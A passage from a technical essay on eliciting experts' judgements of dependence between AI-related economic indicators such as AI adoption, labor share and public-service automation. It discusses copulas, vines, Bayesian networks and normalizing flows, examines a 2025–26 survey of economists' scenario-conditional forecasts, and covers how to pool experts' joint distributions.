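Few experts have opinions about a limit, so analysts ask about extreme but imaginable thresholds. Arbenz and Canestraro (2012), in *Estimating Copulas for Insurance from Scarce Observations, Expert Opinion and Prior Information*, use a method similar to the economist's in the scenario-mapping example, but for extreme values. The expert lists what could make the first quantity extremely large, judges how likely each cause is to be responsible, and gives the chance that the second quantity is also extremely large in each case.

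Four actuaries used this method on Danish fire insurance, with monthly losses to buildings as the first quantity and losses to tenants as the second. They named five causes of extreme losses: one very large fire, many small unrelated fires, a series of arsons, terrorism, and riots. One actuary attributed 70% of extreme building losses to a single large fire, and gave such a fire a 95% chance of causing extreme losses to tenants as well. That actuary's overall probability was 0.74, and the others gave 0.56, 0.44 and 0.40.

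Arbenz and Canestraro then used a Gumbel copula to combine these answers with 132 months of claims and a rough prior estimate of 0.2. The combined estimate of tail dependence was 0.34, with a 90% interval of 0.24 to 0.43. Three of the four actuaries had answered above that interval, so the claims and the prior pulled the estimate well below most of the experts' answers. AI adoption has no comparable record, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the experts.

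The last step strictly requires the chance of an extreme second loss given both the cause and an extreme first loss, whereas Arbenz and Canestraro ask for the chance given the cause alone. The difference matters because a large fire that has already done record damage to buildings is probably worse for tenants than a typical large fire. For the indicators, the question should be about futures in which AI becomes much more capable and adoption has also passed 60%. Suppose the economist attributes 70% of such high adoption to more capable AI, 20% to subsidies and 10% to a shortage of workers, and gives the non-labor share a 55%, 15% and 10% chance of passing 47% in the three cases. Her answers imply an overall chance of 0.385 + 0.03 + 0.01, or 42.5%, which lies between the t and Gumbel figures in the table and well above the normal one.

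The other approach repeats the exceedance question at several quantiles. In *Expert Judgment research coda* (2013), Willy Aspinall describes asking specialists on ice sheets for the chance that one quantity exceeds its median if another exceeds its own, and then for the same chance at the 95th percentiles. The two answers suggest which copula to use, since Gumbel and reversed Clayton copulas have tail dependence, while normal and Frank copulas do not. Werner and colleagues describe a version with more quantiles, in which the analyst plots the answers beside the curves of candidate copulas, rejects the obvious misfits by eye and tests the rest formally.

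Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, report a full study of this kind. At two workshops in 2018, 22 glaciologists judged how snow accumulation, run-off and ice discharge into the sea are related within and between the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. If an expert answered 70% at the medians, an answer of about 31% at the 95th percentiles pointed to a normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, and an answer of 50% pointed to a Gumbel copula. Some experts preferred words to probabilities, and the analysts eventually translated every response to a seven-level scale, so the data support only a coarse choice of copula.

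With five degrees of warming by 2100, the weighted experts gave a 1% chance that the ice sheets would add more than two metres to sea level when all the processes were treated as independent, and a 4.8% chance when their judgements of dependence were included. The average rise hardly changed, at 589 mm and 587 mm. The second calculation included every kind of dependence, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from tail dependence. Arbenz and Canestraro had already used their actuaries' answers to estimate a loss that monthly fire claims would exceed only 1% of the time, although Kurowicka and colleagues believe the workshops were the first to elicit tail dependence and use it to quantify a risk.

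An economist's answers may not be precise enough to choose between copula families. At the 10% thresholds, the normal and t copulas differ by six percentage points, and an economist can easily be off by five. In that case, the analyst can simulate the joint scenario with each family and report both results. Asking how likely the non-labor share is to be extremely low if adoption is extremely high can also help identify a t copula.

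### Vines

The three-indicator version of the Gumbel copula has a single parameter, so every pair of indicators has the same dependence. The normal copula lets each pair have its own correlation but has no tail dependence. Vine copulas avoid both limits by building a joint distribution out of two-variable copulas.

With three indicators, the analyst puts one in the middle, say adoption, and chooses a copula for adoption and the non-labor share and another for adoption and automation. A third copula describes how the non-labor share and automation are related once adoption is known. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the ranks of adoption, the non-labor share and automation, the density of the whole copula is the product

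c(u₁, u₂, u₃) = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₁₃(u₁, u₃) × c₂₃|₁(v₂, v₃),

where v₂ and v₃ are the ranks of the non-labor share and automation among futures with the same adoption. Each piece can come from a different family. The economist could have a Gumbel copula between adoption and the non-labor share, because she fears that extremes will coincide there, and normal copulas for the other two. To simulate a future, the computer draws adoption, then the non-labor share given adoption, then automation given both.

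This construction also prevents contradictory correlations. Suppose all three pieces are normal and adoption has a correlation of 0.8 with both the non-labor share and automation. The conditional correlation s between the non-labor share and automation, given adoption, can then be anything from −1 to 1. Their overall correlation is 0.64 + 0.36s, which always falls between 0.28 and 1. An economist who gives 0.1 for the conditional correlation can therefore keep her answer.

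However, the conditional link is the hardest of the three to judge, and Kurowicka and colleagues avoided asking for it. They asked experts only about simple pairs, then searched for conditional copulas that would reproduce the answers, and sometimes found none. One glaciologist considered run-off and accumulation in Greenland unrelated overall but strongly linked at the extremes, and considered each strongly linked to discharge across the whole range. This expert gave a 70% chance that run-off would exceed its 95th percentile if discharge did, but the best fit the analysts found gave only 47%.

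In practice, analysts who use vines also assume that the conditional copula stays the same whatever the middle indicator's value, so the link between the non-labor share and automation would be as strong at 30% adoption as at 70%. This is a substantial assumption here, because the domains might reinforce each other more strongly once AI has spread widely. The analyst can test it with one extra question, by asking for the conditional link at two levels of adoption. The choice of middle indicator also affects the joint distribution, unless all the copulas are normal.

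Torre and colleagues calculated how often two simulated truss structures would fail under loads that were not joined by a normal copula. Assuming a normal copula gave biased results, while a vine fitted to a limited number of observations gave much more accurate ones. An expert's dozen answers contain far less information than such a data set, so more of the vine would depend on the analyst's choices.

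### Bayesian networks and the problem of loops

A non-parametric Bayesian network puts a normal copula on a graph of arrows. Each arrow carries a rank correlation, which is conditional if the indicator it points to already has other arrows pointing to it. The network is called non-parametric because the marginals can have any shape. As in a vine, each correlation can take any value between −1 and 1 without contradicting the others, which is why Rongen and colleagues chose this kind of network for the tributaries. Their experts could also think in terms of causes and had to specify correlations only for the arrows they drew.

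Leaving out an arrow between two indicators means assuming that any dependence between them comes through other indicators. Suppose the economist draws arrows from adoption to the non-labor share and from adoption to automation, with normal correlations of 0.50 and 0.40, but no arrow between the non-labor share and automation. The correlation between those two in the network is then 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, instead of the 0.30 that she gave earlier. This lowers the chance that all three pass their 10% thresholds from 1.06% to 0.92%. The difference is small here, but an expert may not think of leaving out an arrow as an answer.

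These networks use a normal copula, so they cannot represent tail dependence, and Rongen and colleagues therefore did not ask their experts about it. Kurowicka and colleagues remove this restriction by placing a two-variable copula of any family on each arrow, which combines the graph with the flexibility of a vine copula.

Feedback between domains would form a loop, which neither kind of network allows. A network calculates the probability of a future by multiplying one conditional probability for each indicator. Suppose the economist thinks that a low labor share raises the chance of heavy automation from 20% to 80%, and that heavy automation raises the chance of a low labor share by the same amount. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both occurring, 0.64 for neither, and 0.04 for each of the two cases where only one occurs. These add up to 1.36 instead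 of 1, so they don't form a probability distribution.

For a forecast at a single date, the analyst can easily remove the loop. The expert's answers fit one joint distribution, with a 40% chance of both, 40% of neither and 10% for each mixed case. The analyst gets it by giving a low labor share a 50% chance and keeping only the arrow from labor share to automation. Keeping only the opposite arrow would give the same distribution, because dependence has no direction. Neither version records that the expert believed in feedback.

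Drawing each indicator at two dates keeps that record. Suppose the normal scores of the non-labor share and automation have a correlation of 0.30 in 2028. By 2030 each score equals 0.7 times its own 2028 score, plus 0.2 times the other's, plus an independent new influence. The correlation in 2030 is then 0.49 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.44. If neither score depended on the other's 2028 score, the correlation would fall to 0.15. An expert who believes in feedback between the indicators should therefore expect their correlation to rise over time. A jump in AI capability between the two dates could also raise it.

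### Minimum-information copulas

Each family described so far adds beliefs that the expert never stated. A minimum-information copula is meant to add as few as possible. It is the copula closest to independence among those that fit the expert's answers, with closeness measured by relative information, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The answer to be fitted can be a rank correlation. Werner and colleagues also describe versions in which experts judge the average value of some function of the two quantities, and the analyst can choose a function that corresponds to something the experts have observed.

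Suppose the economist has said only that each pair of the three indicators has a two-thirds chance of ending on the same side of their medians. Each indicator can end above or below its median, so there are eight combinations. The minimum-information solution gives a 25% probability to all three ending above, 25% to all three ending below, and one twelfth to each of the other six combinations. Within each combination, it spreads the probability evenly over the ranks.

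The even spread and the normal copula both give a 25% chance that all three indicators are above their medians. At the 10% thresholds, the even spread gives only a 0.2% chance that all three pass, compared with 1.6% for the normal copula and 3.5% for the Gumbel. When adoption is in its top 10%, the chance that the non-labor share is also in its top 10% is 13% under the even spread and 32% under the normal copula. Staying close to independence thus assumes that extremes seldom coincide. An analyst who uses the method for a rare joint scenario should therefore include at least one question about the extremes among the constraints, as the sequential partitioning of the terrorism study does.

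Where even a minimal assumption seems too much, the alternative is to report the whole range of joint probabilities that the answers allow.

### Normalizing flows

Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, propose a method that doesn't require choosing a copula family. A normalizing flow starts with independent draws from a simple distribution and passes them through a series of reversible transformations controlled by neural networks. The method simulates answers from the resulting distribution, compares them with the expert's, and adjusts the networks to minimize the mismatch.

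Step 2 of the normal simulation is a simple transformation of this sort. It shifts the second score by a fixed multiple of the first and scales the new part by a constant. In a flow, both the shift and the scale can depend on the first score in any way that fits the answers. The economist's colleague expects labor share to peak at moderate adoption, so the shift must rise and then fall. A flow can learn this shape, whereas a normal copula would reduce his view to one correlation.

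Bockting and colleagues developed the method for prior distributions in Bayesian statistics, where the unknowns are the parameters of a model and the expert answers questions about data that the model predicts. The same training would work if the unknowns were the indicators themselves. They tested it in four simulation studies, which don't show how well it would work with economists who contradict themselves and tire after an hour.

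Bockting and colleagues also point out that a more flexible distribution needs more input from the expert, including about dependence. With only a few answers, many different flows fit equally well, and they may differ on everything the expert was not asked. Bockting and colleagues therefore run the training several times and either choose a plausible result together with the expert or average the results. The analyst could use each run to calculate the chance that all three indicators pass their thresholds. If the runs gave 0.5% and 4%, the expert's answers would not be enough to determine that chance, and another question about the extremes would help more than further training.

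The analyst also needs to check for contradictory answers, because a flow produces a valid distribution even from those. Given correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the training would settle on a compromise without an error message, and the only trace would be a mismatch that further training doesn't remove. The analyst can find it by comparing each answer with what the finished distribution implies, and can then ask the economist about the answers that don't match.

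## Forecasts made conditional on scenarios of AI progress

Some recent surveys about AI elicit dependence between indicators indirectly. The analyst describes a few scenarios of AI progress and asks each expert for the probability of each scenario and a forecast of every indicator in it. If an economist expects high adoption and a low labor share when AI progress is rapid, and the reverse when it is slow, her answers imply that the two indicators are related.

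This approach is convenient because each question is an ordinary forecast that assumes a given scenario, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of indicators. With three scenarios, ten indicators need thirty forecasts and three scenario probabilities, but no judgements about the 45 pairs of indicators. To simulate a future, the computer picks a scenario according to its probability and then draws each indicator independently from its distribution in that scenario. This corresponds to the graph with AI capability as a common driver and no arrows between the indicators.

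### A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to question five groups about the US economy. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

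Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those who were invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists and to North American ones. The weighting had little effect on most results, but it lowered the median forecast of labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress from 58% to 55%.

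The three scenarios describe what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. A capability counts only if AI can match today's human cost and reliability. The instructions also list regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI as factors that could delay its use.

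Each respondent estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. On average, economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. Their estimates varied widely, with a quarter of them giving the slow scenario less than 17% and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

For each economic outcome, respondents gave an unconditional forecast, which reflects everything they believe, and one forecast for each scenario. The table shows the economists' medians for 2030. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years.

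| US outcome in 2030 | Recent value | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

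Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. (One chart in the paper puts it at 59.1% in the rapid scenario, because the chart includes only people with usable forecasts for both 2030 and 2050.)

The forecasts differ more between scenarios by 2050. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress, labor force participation of 55.0% and 59.2%, a top-10% wealth share of 80.0% and 73.1%, and a labor share of 45.0% and 52.0%. AI experts expect larger effects from rapid progress, with growth of 5.3% and a labor share of 40%. Economists who explained why advanced AI would change growth so little most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers.

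### What the questionnaire covers

This survey includes two of the three indicators in the running example but defines them differently. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for labor share in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, and defines adoption as the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Unlike the Census measure, this definition of adoption reflects how much people use AI.

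The questionnaire has no question about public-service automation. The closest measure is in a chart of the labor force by type of work, where an "other" category consists mainly of public-sector and agricultural workers. It falls from 17% of the labor force in 2025 to 14% in 2030, or 11% in the rapid scenario. Respondents did not forecast this share. Karger and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the median forecasts for the other categories from 100%, so it also includes any discrepancy that arises because separate medians need not add up to 100%.

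For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, survey respondents gave medians and 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles for growth, participation, unemployment, the top-10% wealth share and median household income. For the slow and moderate scenarios, they gave only medians. For labor share and AI-assisted hours, they gave only medians in every case, so the survey does not provide a marginal distribution for either.

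No question about economic outcomes has respondents forecast one outcome given the value of another. The policy questions come closest, because respondents forecast what growth and participation would be if the government adopted a particular policy. But that condition is an action rather than new information. For example, economists expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by two percentage points and leave growth unchanged. If they are right, uncertainty about whether the government will adopt such a policy makes participation harder to predict but does not link it to growth.

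### Checking the scenario forecasts against each other

An expert's unconditional mean should equal the average of her scenario means, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' medians come close to satisfying this rule for growth, with a weighted average of 2.47% against an unconditional 2.5%, and for participation, with 60.8% against 61.0%. The gap is larger for AI-assisted hours, with 12.6% against 10.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean the economists contradicted themselves, because the rule applies to means, and a small chance of very high AI use raises the mean more than the median.

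Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's answers. They asked the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check to review them, but said that nobody had to change a forecast they believed. They discarded answers only when the unconditional forecast fell outside the range of the three scenario forecasts, which is a contradiction. The procedure changed the results slightly, for example lowering the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

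The check on the weighted average appears too loose to catch anything. As printed, it flags an answer only if the weighted average differs from the unconditional forecast by more than five times that forecast. An economist who expected participation of 61% would be flagged only if the weighted average of their scenario forecasts exceeded 366%. The factor of five may be a misprint.

Two other checks could affect dependence. One flagged forecasts that did not rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one, and the other flagged forecasts that moved in the opposite direction from those of more than 85% of the sample. The economist's colleague, who expects labor share to be highest at moderate adoption, might well have received an email asking him to reconsider. If people like him changed their answers, the forecasts would show the outcomes moving together across scenarios more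 consistently than the respondents first thought.

Only one check compared forecasts of different outcomes. It flagged people whose forecasts for unemployment and three types of employment added up to more than 100% of the labor force. Forecasts of growth and participation cannot contradict each other in this way.

### From scenarios to a correlation

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their means at the same time. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the two quantities' deviations from their means in each possible future, then averages the products. Dividing covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation.

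The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two quantities X and Y into two parts, using the scenario S:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | S)] + Cov(E[X | S], E[Y | S]).

The first part is the average covariance within scenarios, which reflects, for example, whether growth and participation would still move together if we knew that AI progress had been moderate. The second part is the covariance of the scenario means, which is positive if both quantities are higher in the same scenarios and negative if one is higher where the other is lower.

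The survey provides information only about the second part. The calculation below assumes that growth and participation are independent within each scenario, which makes the first part zero. It also uses the economists' 2030 medians in place of means.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Growth | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.47 |
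| Participation | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 60.81 |
| Growth minus its average | −0.47 | +0.13 | +0.83 | |
| Participation minus its average | +0.69 | −0.11 | −1.51 | |
| Product × probability | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.31 |

The covariance is −0.31. The standard deviations for the economists as a group are 1.49 points for growth and 3.98 points for participation, so the implied correlation is −0.31 / (1.49 × 3.98), or about −0.05.

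The same calculation for 2050 also gives −0.05. For 2030 it gives −0.05 between participation and the top-10% wealth share, and +0.08 between growth and the wealth share. These relationships are much weaker than a reader would probably expect from the scenario medians alone. Growth rises from each scenario to the next while participation falls, and the correlation between the two sets of medians is −0.99. The three pairs of medians lie almost on a line, but they don't measure how widely the possible outcomes scatter around each point.

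The economists' forecasts of participation vary widely. Their median is 2.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but their unconditional distribution, pooled across economists, spans 8.3 points between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, from 56.9% to 65.2%. Even in the rapid scenario, the range is 53.1% to 64.4%, which covers most of the unconditional range. These economists would therefore learn fairly little about participation from knowing which scenario came true.

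A correlation of −0.05 understates how much the scenarios affect the probability of rare combinations. Suppose growth and participation follow normal distributions in each scenario, centered on the medians above. Karger and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.98 and 4.46 points for the rapid scenario, and 1.36 and 3.84 for the other two combined. Growth above 4.4% and participation below 55.7% then each have a probability of about 10%. They occur together with a probability of 1.4%, compared with 1.0% if they were independent and 1.2% in a normal copula with a correlation of −0.05. The rapid scenario accounts for about three fifths of that 1.4%, although its own probability is only 14%.

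AI-assisted hours and labor share would be more relevant to gradual disempowerment, since they are close to two of the indicators in the running example. The covariance of their scenario medians is −5.0, and the medians again lie almost on a line. But the survey has no standard deviations for these outcomes, so the correlation depends on the ones the analyst assumes. If people's forecasts within a scenario had standard deviations of 2 points for AI-assisted hours and 0.5 for labor share, the correlation would be −0.83. With standard deviations of 6 and 3 points, it would be −0.20. The second pair is probably closer to the truth, because the economist's 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles for labor share were nine points apart, which implies a standard deviation of almost 3.

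### How much of the uncertainty the scenarios explain

Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance of each pooled distribution into four parts. They fitted a smooth distribution to each person's quantiles. They had no ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and calculated their distribution by removing the rapid scenario from the unconditional distribution.

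For some people this was impossible. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5, but also gives a 20% chance to a rapid scenario in which she expects 5%. The rapid scenario alone would contribute more variance than her whole unconditional forecast has, so the remaining distribution would need a negative variance. Karger and colleagues dropped such cases, which made up as much as a fifth of the economists' answers on some questions.

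The results for the remaining economists were as follows.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

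The last two rows together are the share that the scenarios explain, which is about 5% for growth and 3% for participation in 2030. The correlation that the scenarios create cannot exceed, in magnitude, the square root of the product of the two shares. For growth and participation, this limit is √(0.051 × 0.032), or 0.04, which is close to the magnitude of the −0.05 from the medians. For the five outcomes that Karger and colleagues analyzed this way, the two-scenario version could contribute at most about 0.06 to any correlation in 2030.

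Karger and colleagues also use the table to examine why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve and largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite, because disagreement within scenarios contributes 16.1% of the variance in growth, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities contributes only 0.3%.

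The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cunningham's view. Disagreement about probabilities can contribute to the variance only if the scenarios lead to different growth rates, and these economists expect the rates to be similar. Even if 14% of them had been sure of rapid progress and the rest sure it would not happen, this disagreement could have contributed no more than about 5% of the variance. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides the wide disagreement about which of those two is more likely. The result shows that disagreement about AI progress has little effect on these economists' growth forecasts, but it doesn't show that they agree about AI progress.

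Karger and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with bundling cognitive work and robotics in each scenario. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture different mixes of the two, and the analysis would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small, because people who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

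### What the low correlation does not mean

The −0.05 correlation comes only from differences between the AI scenarios. It would equal the economists' full correlation only if growth and participation were unrelated within every scenario, and nobody asked the economists whether this was the case.

If the correlation within each scenario is c, the overall correlation is roughly 0.94c − 0.05. Within-scenario correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 would give overall correlations of −0.52 and +0.42. The scenario forecasts fit both equally well, and they also fit nearly perfect dependence in either direction, so they barely narrow the possible range.

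Some evidence suggests that c is not zero. Karger and colleagues separated the people who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress from those who expected less. The table shows each group's median participation forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| Group | Year | Growth forecast of 5% or more | Growth forecast below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2030 | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Economists | 2050 | 46.6% | 58.0% |
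| Superforecasters | 2050 | 30.0% | 59.0% |

The economists who expected the fastest growth also expected many more people to leave the labor force. The high-growth groups are small, with only 15 economists and ten superforecasters, but the direction is the same in every row. However, this correlation is between people. It could arise even if each economist considered growth and participation unrelated given her own view of how the economy works, because economists with more dramatic views could give extreme forecasts for both. How much of the correlation appears in a group's joint forecast depends on how the analyst combines the experts' forecasts.

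An individual expert could have reasons to expect a positive link between growth and labor force participation. In a shorter account of the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes economists' written explanations, including the argument that many people leaving the workforce would lower GDP. An aging population and declining immigration could also reduce both growth and participation, whatever happens to AI. The link could also be negative, because AI progress can vary a good deal within the moderate scenario, and more capable systems would probably raise growth and lower participation. The overall sign of c is therefore hard to guess from the survey.

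The implied correlation also depends on the choice of spread. The pooled distribution is wider than a typical economist's own because it includes disagreement between economists. The median economist gave 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of 1.0% and 4.0% for growth, and 57.3% and 65.0% for participation. With these ranges, the scenarios imply a correlation of about −0.09, which is stronger than with the pooled distribution but still close to zero.

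The mismatch in dates may also weaken the result. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, whereas the participation forecast is for the beginning of that year and the growth forecast covers the five years before it. In some versions of the rapid scenario, the most capable systems would arrive after the period the forecasts cover. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, since the correlation for 2050 is just as low. The 2050 forecasts have a different weakness, because the slow scenario describes AI only in 2030 and AI may catch up in the following twenty years.

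Karger and colleagues estimate that AI causes roughly half of the seven-point fall in participation by 2050 under rapid progress, and they convert that half to about ten million jobs. They get this estimate by comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, but they caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ in other ways too. The difference between scenarios therefore does not show what slowing AI down would do.

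Forecasts conditional on scenarios omit any effect of one indicator on another, which is their most important omission for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. If a collapse in labor income pushed a government to automate its offices, the effect would appear only within a scenario, as a higher chance of automation in the futures where labor's share of income had fallen furthest.

### A monthly panel and a public forecasting hub

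The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers every month. In February 2026 it gave 231 experts a shortened version of the main survey's questionnaire, and Karger and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, against 10% in the main survey. The difference may reflect the sample or the date, since most of the main survey's fieldwork came earlier.

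Within scenarios, the panel's forecasts were much closer to those in the main survey. Under rapid progress, the panel's economists expected growth of 3.0% and participation of 59.7% in 2030, compared with 3.3% and 59.3% in the main survey. The higher probability of rapid progress therefore did not produce a stronger link between growth and participation. Repeating the calculation for a typical respondent, with the panel's median probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, gives a correlation of −0.04 for its economists.

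Its 51 computer scientists expected larger differences between scenarios, with growth of 2.5% under slow progress and 5.0% under rapid progress, and participation of 62.0% and 57.4% respectively. Their answers imply a correlation of −0.17 between growth and participation. The choice of experts can therefore affect the result more than the probability they assign to rapid progress, although this correlation is still modest and again leaves out variation within each scenario.

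The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes its forecasts one indicator at a time. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines users' predictions into running forecasts of US employment, pay, working hours, graduate unemployment and workers' share of income. The median forecast for overall employment is a rise of 1% by 2027, a fall of 0.5% by 2030 and a fall of 4% by 2035. Forecasters also expect median wages to grow and the working week to be nearly two hours shorter by 2035.

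The hub's commentary combines some of these forecasts into a story in which wages grow despite falling employment. The separate forecasts do not establish that these outcomes would occur together. Wages may grow most in futures where employment holds up and stagnate where it collapses. Or they may grow most where employment collapses, because the median wage rises automatically when low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the figures.

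Individual forecasters on the hub also mention uncertainties that an AI scenario may not resolve. One forecaster's main uncertainties over five to ten years are the policy response and how quickly workers adjust. Another thinks public opposition might lead to a pause in AI development. A strong policy response could change employment, wages and labor share together at any given level of AI capability. This would create the within-scenario dependence that the calculations above set to zero.

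A survey that uses scenarios could ask about this directly by adding one question per pair of indicators: "Suppose AI progress is moderate, and growth ends above your median for that scenario. How likely is participation to end above its median?" An answer of 50% would support the assumption of independence. If the answer were 40% in every scenario, the overall correlation would change from −0.05 to about −0.34 with normal copulas, so a ten-point difference in this answer would affect the correlation more than all the scenario forecasts combined. Respondents would also have to give a median and a range for each indicator in each scenario. The survey by Karger and colleagues asked for these only in the rapid scenario.

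## Combining and testing experts' judgements of dependence

A survey that asked every respondent for a joint forecast would produce dozens of joint distributions, but most users would want a single one. Averaging probabilities is a reasonable way to combine forecasts of one indicator. With several indicators, averaging the joint distributions can produce dependence that no expert believes in, and other ways of averaging can hide dependence that all of them believe in.

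### Averaging joint distributions or averaging correlations

Suppose economist A gives an 80% chance that AI adoption will exceed 40% and an 80% chance that labor share will end below 57%. Economist B gives each a 20% chance. Both consider the indicators independent, so the chance of high adoption with a low labor share is 64% for A and 4% for B.

An analyst who trusts the two economists equally can average their joint distributions, a method called linear pooling. The pooled chance of high adoption with a low labor share is then 34%. Each event alone has a pooled chance of 50%, so independence would give 25%. The pooled forecast therefore contains a negative relationship between adoption and labor share, equivalent to a correlation of −0.54 in a normal copula, although neither economist believes the two are related.

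The analyst could instead average the marginals and the correlations separately. The average correlation is zero, and the chance of the combination is 25%.

The 34% is the right forecast for someone who thinks either A or B is right but doesn't know which. For this person, news of high adoption is evidence for A's view, which raises the chance of a low labor share from 50% to 68%. The zero describes what the economists believe about the link between adoption and labor share. It would be a mistake to report the −0.54 as an expert view that the two are related, or to cite it as evidence that losses in one domain worsen losses in another.

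Linear pooling also assumes that each economist is either right about both indicators or wrong about both. That makes sense if A expects powerful AI and B doesn't, because that one disagreement explains why their forecasts differ on both indicators. But if they disagree about adoption because of procurement habits and about labor share because of trade unions, A could easily be right about one and B about the other, and 25% would be the better figure. The analyst can ask them for their reasons to find out which case applies.

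Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025) sets out both kinds of pooling for single quantities. In this example, the logarithmic pool preserves independence. With equal weights, the geometric mean of 64% and 4% is 16%, and both economists already give 16% to each mixed case, so each of the four combinations ends up with 25%. The logarithmic pool preserves independence whenever every expert considers two whole indicators independent. Werner and colleagues describe both linear and logarithmic pools as unable to preserve independence, which is true of events in general but not in this case. However, if one expert gives a future zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero.

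Experts can also agree on the marginals but disagree about the dependence. Suppose one economist puts the correlation between adoption and the non-labor share at 0.5 and another puts it at −0.5. The average correlation is zero, which gives a 1% chance that both indicators pass thresholds that each has a 10% chance of passing. Averaging the two joint distributions instead gives about 1.7%, because the chance is 3.2% under the first economist's distribution and 0.07% under the second's. Averaging correlations thus understates the chance of a rare combination when experts disagree about the sign. The analyst can also average joint probabilities when experts disagree about the copula family, but there is no obvious way to average a Gumbel copula's parameter with a normal correlation.

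An average of valid correlation tables is always a valid table, but it can lose the structure that experts drew in a graph. Suppose expert A gives a correlation of 0.8 between adoption and the non-labor share and 0.2 between adoption and public-service automation, while expert B gives 0.2 and 0.8. Both think that the non-labor share and automation are related only through adoption, which implies a correlation of 0.16 between them. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16. But two correlations of 0.5 with adoption would imply 0.25 under that structure, so the averaged table contains a direct link of −0.12 that neither expert drew. Averaging only the links in the graph, and calculating the remaining correlation from them, avoids this.

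### Forecasts that vary together across experts

In a survey, respondents who forecast high adoption may also forecast a low labor share. This correlation across respondents can have the opposite sign from the dependence each respondent believes exists between adoption and labor share.

Suppose three economists have medians of 30%, 40% and 60% for adoption and 54%, 57% and 60% for labor share. Each has a standard deviation of 12 points for adoption and 2.7 for labor share, and each believes the correlation between them is −0.5. The economists who forecast higher adoption also forecast a higher labor share. By the law of total covariance, with economists in place of scenarios, the covariance is −16.2 within each forecast and +30 between their central forecasts. The pooled distribution therefore has a positive correlation of about 0.22, even though each economist believes the correlation is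 negative.

This pattern could come from a real difference in outlook or from definitions alone, for example if the economists who count any paid AI subscription as adoption also happen to use a labor share series that includes the self-employed. The link Karger and colleagues found between economists' forecasts of growth and labor force participation is also a correlation across economists.

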